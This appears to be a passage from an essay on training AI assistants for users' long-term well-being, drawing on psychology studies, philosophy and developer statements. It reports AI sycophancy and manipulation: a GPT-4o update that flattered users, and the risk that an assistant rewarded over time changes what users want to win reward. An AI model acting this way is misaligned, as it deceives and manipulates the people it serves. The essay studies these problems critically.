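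The participants' reasons are more informative than the averages. One participant had confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed, so her second rating was clearly better informed. Another said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how affirming the chatbot was. She may have become a better judge, but she was using a standard that the study had helped to create. Most of the conversations were about homework, and two days is often long enough to find out whether a homework answer was right, though not to find out how valuable a conversation about a death was.

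Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about one of two subjects. One group discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the control group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its tips about hobbies.

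Right after talking to a chatbot, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Three weeks later, there was no detectable difference. A developer who trained an assistant on people's mood at the end of the conversation would therefore have taught it to steer them from their problems to their hobbies. But a developer who waited three weeks to measure well-being would have learned very little about which conversation was better, perhaps because 20 minutes with a chatbot seldom affects how people feel weeks later.

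The trial also showed a problem with asking people whether advice helped. When asked on a five-point scale how much better the advice had made them feel, people who followed it gave ratings about one point higher than those who didn't. The gap was the same for advice about hobbies, and in both groups the well-being of those who followed the advice had also improved more. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better anyway. Likewise, a mourner may thank the assistant for a recovery she would have made without it.

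### What memory leaves out

Even someone who knows exactly what happened can misjudge how it felt. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students put the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

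The longer trial included everything bad about the shorter one, plus another half minute of pain. Yet most students remembered it as less uncomfortable overall. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the way people summarize an experience, relying mostly on its worst moment and its last:

remembered discomfort ≈ (worst moment + final moment)/2

During the trials, the students had turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. In the short trial, the rating was about 8.4 after 60 seconds, which was both the worst moment and the end. In the long trial, it was about 8.3 after 60 seconds and dropped to about 5.7 by the end. The formula gives 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one, correctly predicting that most people would prefer the long one. The 11 students who felt little or no relief as the water warmed split almost evenly between the two trials.

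An assistant trained on such memories would learn to end conversations well. It might talk with the woman about her loss for half an hour and then ask for her mother's best joke. That could be good for her, and good counsellors presumably do something similar. But the same training would also reward the assistant for adding ten mildly sad minutes to a very sad conversation when she would rather have gone to bed.

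Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, and nothing the students said suggested that the extra pain was worth it to them. One student, after comparing the lengths of the trials, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. It is harder to show that a mourner's judgement is mistaken. If a woman remembers a bad month fondly because it ended with her brother's visit, she may think that the visit matters more than the number of bad days, and she may be right.

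### Praising what was hard

People also tend to think well of things that were difficult or unpleasant to get. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills invited 63 college women to join a discussion group about sex. A third of them first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, a third read milder words, and the rest joined without a test. They all then listened to the same recording, supposedly of the group, which the researchers had made as dull as they could. In it, students mumbled and contradicted each other about the sexual behaviour of animals.

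The women who took the embarrassing test gave the group an average total of 195 points out of a possible 255. Those who took the mild test gave it 171, and those who took none gave it 167. Aronson and Mills explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. People dislike thinking that they went through an ordeal to join a boring group, and the easiest way to relieve the discomfort is to decide that the group isn't boring. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people also received a reward for completing it.

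Working on something can also make people value it more. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had people assemble IKEA boxes, fold origami and build with Lego. The builders thought their amateurish creations were worth about as much as experts' work. The effect faded when people failed to finish or had to take their creation apart.

These findings weaken the case that people rate difficult experiences more fairly in hindsight. The physics students who underrated an active class might overrate it a year later. If the woman has cried through a long conversation about her mother, she has a motive to conclude that the conversation did her good.

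Researchers could measure this bias in a subject that has exams. They could randomly give students one of two equally demanding kinds of hint, only one of which teaches the method, and make sure that everyone eventually finishes the problems. A month later, the students would rate the hints and take a test. If they rated the useless hints as highly as the useful ones, their ratings would mostly reflect effort.

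### When the experience changes the judge

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. Friends who have already done it say it's wonderful. But you can't know what it is like until you have done it, and it would change what you care about, so your friends' enthusiasm may show only that vampires like being vampires. Paul thinks some real choices are like this, such as whether to have a first child. A person can't make such a choice by imagining how each future would feel, and she will probably judge it afterwards by new standards.

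Critics have replied that people can learn a lot from others who were once in their position. Consulting those people is a good way to predict whether you will be glad, but it doesn't show whether your later gladness should decide the matter.

Losing a parent may well change a person in this way, and so may months of nightly conversation with an assistant. Suppose the woman could take either of two paths, and each person she might become would rate both paths out of 10 as follows.

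| | The woman who was mostly reassured | The woman who mostly talked about her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of months of reassurance | 8 | 4 |
| Rating of months of talking | 5 | 8 |

Each is glad she took her path and thinks the other would have been worse. A developer can collect only the two 8s and might conclude that the assistant can't go wrong.

Training on later ratings could make this worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded over a long period can earn high reward by changing what a user wants instead of helping her. One safeguard would be to ask the woman at the start which changes she would welcome. She might say she wants to miss her mother less painfully without losing interest in talking about her.

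### What later gladness counts for

Suppose she did have the harder conversation. In June she says she is glad she did, but her mood diary shows that her spring was worse than it would have been with reassurance. The theories of well-being disagree about which evidence to believe.

A hedonist should trust the diary, because on this view her gladness in June is just one more pleasant moment to add to the total. As a report on the spring, it may be no more accurate than the students' memories of the cold water. A developer who accepted hedonism would do better to ask users at random times during the week how they feel than to ask them to look back.

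A life-satisfaction theorist will give her gladness more weight, but Sumner would still ask whether it was informed. If she has forgotten how bad April was, and that would matter to her, reading the diary could change her judgement.

For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what she wanted. If she had always wanted to face her mother's death, her gladness in June is evidence that she got what she wanted. If she began to value the conversation only because it had been so painful, it's less clear that an earlier desire was fulfilled.

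Objective-list theorists treat her judgement as evidence about what happened. She may be able to report that the conversation brought her closer to her brother, and friendship is on most of their lists. But no rating, whenever she gave it, could establish that facing the truth was good for her in itself.

### A mode that people choose

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every provider should offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. The assistant would give a short reason whenever it pushed back, and the user could always overrule it.

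Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone's mixed signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but hearing it every night for weeks can keep her from facing the truth, even though no single reply deserves a low rating. The researchers suggest three ways of training against this, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. The second is to train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is to follow people over time and compare whole series of conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to.

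Anderson and colleagues answer four objections to their proposal. The first is that people like assistants trained on ordinary preferences, while one devoted to their well-being would lecture them and drive them away. Anderson and colleagues reply that the default can stay as it is, with the well-being assistant as an optional mode. This protects people who don't want a coach, but it also limits the good the mode can do. A woman writing about her mother late at night is unlikely to go through the settings first, and people who badly need someone to disagree with them may be the least likely to ask for it.

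A second objection is that long-term outcomes are hard to measure and trying to do so invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting only a little information, from people who agree to give it. They point out that companies already train on engagement, which can also shape people's lives, without anyone checking. But volunteers may not be typical. Someone who stopped using the assistant because it upset her probably won't answer its survey three months later.

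Changing the product without changing the training might also be enough, for instance by adding a coach button that gives the model different instructions. Anderson and colleagues reply that training for approval would keep counteracting such instructions. Luettgau and colleagues' trial slightly supports this, because instructing GPT-4o to follow practices from psychological therapy made no detectable difference to people's later well-being. But the trial didn't include a model trained differently, so it can't show that retraining would have done better.

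The remaining objection is paternalism. Anderson and colleagues answer it with choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule the assistant, but admit that some paternalism would remain because defaults and labels also steer people. Some of their comparisons, such as the parent they praise for refusing a child's requests for candy, don't help because the bereaved woman is an adult. A therapist is a better model, since an adult client chooses one and can leave.

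The right to overrule also raises a difficulty that they don't resolve. Suppose a user who asked on Monday to be challenged switches the coach off on Thursday. If she can do this instantly, the coach will challenge her only when she is willing to be challenged. If she can't, the assistant is resisting what she wants now for the sake of what she wanted earlier. She could decide on Monday how much the coach should resist, perhaps by asking a single question before it switches off. The assistant would then be keeping an agreement with her, though she may have made it without knowing what Thursday would be like.

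### Longer horizons without one idea of welfare

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) review research on what repeated use of AI may do to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of who they are. They argue that developers should consider effects over months and years, but they don't want developers to replace people's immediate preferences with a single, fixed conception of welfare. They want developers to identify when short-term and long-term aims conflict, and to say openly whose welfare they are promoting and according to which values.

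The systems that recommend videos and posts show how such an effort can go wrong. According to Denton and colleagues, platforms first selected content for clicks and likes, then realized that these often differed from what users wanted in the longer run, and began to aim for "long-term value". But they mostly measured that value by whether people kept coming back, so a person who couldn't stop scrolling would score very well.

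Denton and colleagues also explain why better measures are seldom used in training. A diary study takes months and covers few people, and so much else happens in their lives that it is hard to tell whether a particular model behavior helped or harmed them. By the time the results arrive, the developer has usually released the model.

One of their more speculative worries is that communities will lose shared mourning, and the solidarity that comes with it, if everyone takes their distress to a private chatbot. That could happen, but someone who talks to a chatbot about a death may still go to the funeral, and nobody has yet measured whether people who confide in chatbots take less part in shared mourning.

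*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that developers should aim directly at human flourishing. It compares work on AI safety to psychology before the field began to study happiness as well as illness. Preventing harm is necessary, it says, but an assistant can break no rules and still do people little good. The authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

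On paternalism, they distinguish guidance a user has consented to from goals someone else has set for her. In the first case, she authorizes the assistant to help her act on her higher-order goals, much as a client relies on a lawyer's judgement but keeps the final decision. They warn against steering people in ways they can't see, and against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximize.

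They also decline to choose between theories of well-being. In their view, the goods these theories name support one another, since virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, and achieving goals brings satisfaction and happiness. That's often true, and in those cases a developer doesn't need to choose a theory. The bereaved woman is a hard case because different theories may support different replies. The assistant has to send one reply, so it will favour one theory even if nobody at the company chose it.

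### When the score takes over

All these proposals need some way of telling whether an assistant is doing people good, which in practice usually means a score. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a person with rich and rather vague values can meet a simple version of them, often a number, and let it take over. Someone buys a fitness tracker to be healthier and ends up caring about steps. A student who came to university out of curiosity ends up caring about her grade average.

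In value capture, a person stops wanting what she originally wanted, or forgets that it was ever more than the number used to measure it. This differs from the familiar problem of people gaming a measure once rewards depend on it, because they still know what they really wanted.

A well-being mode could do this to its users. Suppose an assistant asks the woman to rate her grief every evening and shows her a graph of the ratings. She may find it encouraging, but she may also come to see a falling line as success and an evening spent crying over photographs as a setback. She would then be judging her mourning by the score instead of by her own view of what mourning is for, and she would probably report that the assistant had helped.

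The same could happen to the developer. A team might begin by caring about users' lives, adopt a follow-up questionnaire because it has to measure something, and a year later argue only about how to raise the average score. Waiting six months to survey users doesn't prevent this, because the team can still come to treat the score as the goal.

Refusing to measure anything is hardly better, because the developer would then rely on the clicks and visits it already records. But a developer could use several measures without training on all of them. It might train on follow-up ratings and keep long interviews with a few dozen users only as a check. If the ratings rose while the interviews became more worrying, it would have reason to distrust the ratings. Users needn't see their scores unless they ask to.

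### What developers say they aim for

Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they want more than immediate approval. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. It says Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This test for reliance is close to a desire theorist's. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, and so may endorse relying on Claude for it. The constitution also describes moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful.

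In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. For a personal decision, such as whether to end a relationship, it wanted ChatGPT to help the user think the question through instead of answering it. It also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. This is a retention measure, like those Denton and colleagues criticize in recommender systems. A mourner who returns every night may be getting real help or may be stuck, and this measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

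These documents state aims but don't show how much weight long-term outcomes have in training. OpenAI's account of a failed update offers a rare look at how training signals are combined. In April 2025 the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

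The case supports the claim that training on immediate approval can change what people receive, though OpenAI was describing several changes made together, not an experiment that isolated one. It also fits Nguyen's worry. The results of the company's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no score for that and released the update anyway. It later said it should have paid more attention to those testers.

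Making an assistant less agreeable doesn't automatically please people. Anderson and colleagues note that after some users complained that ChatGPT was too affirming, others complained that it had become cold.
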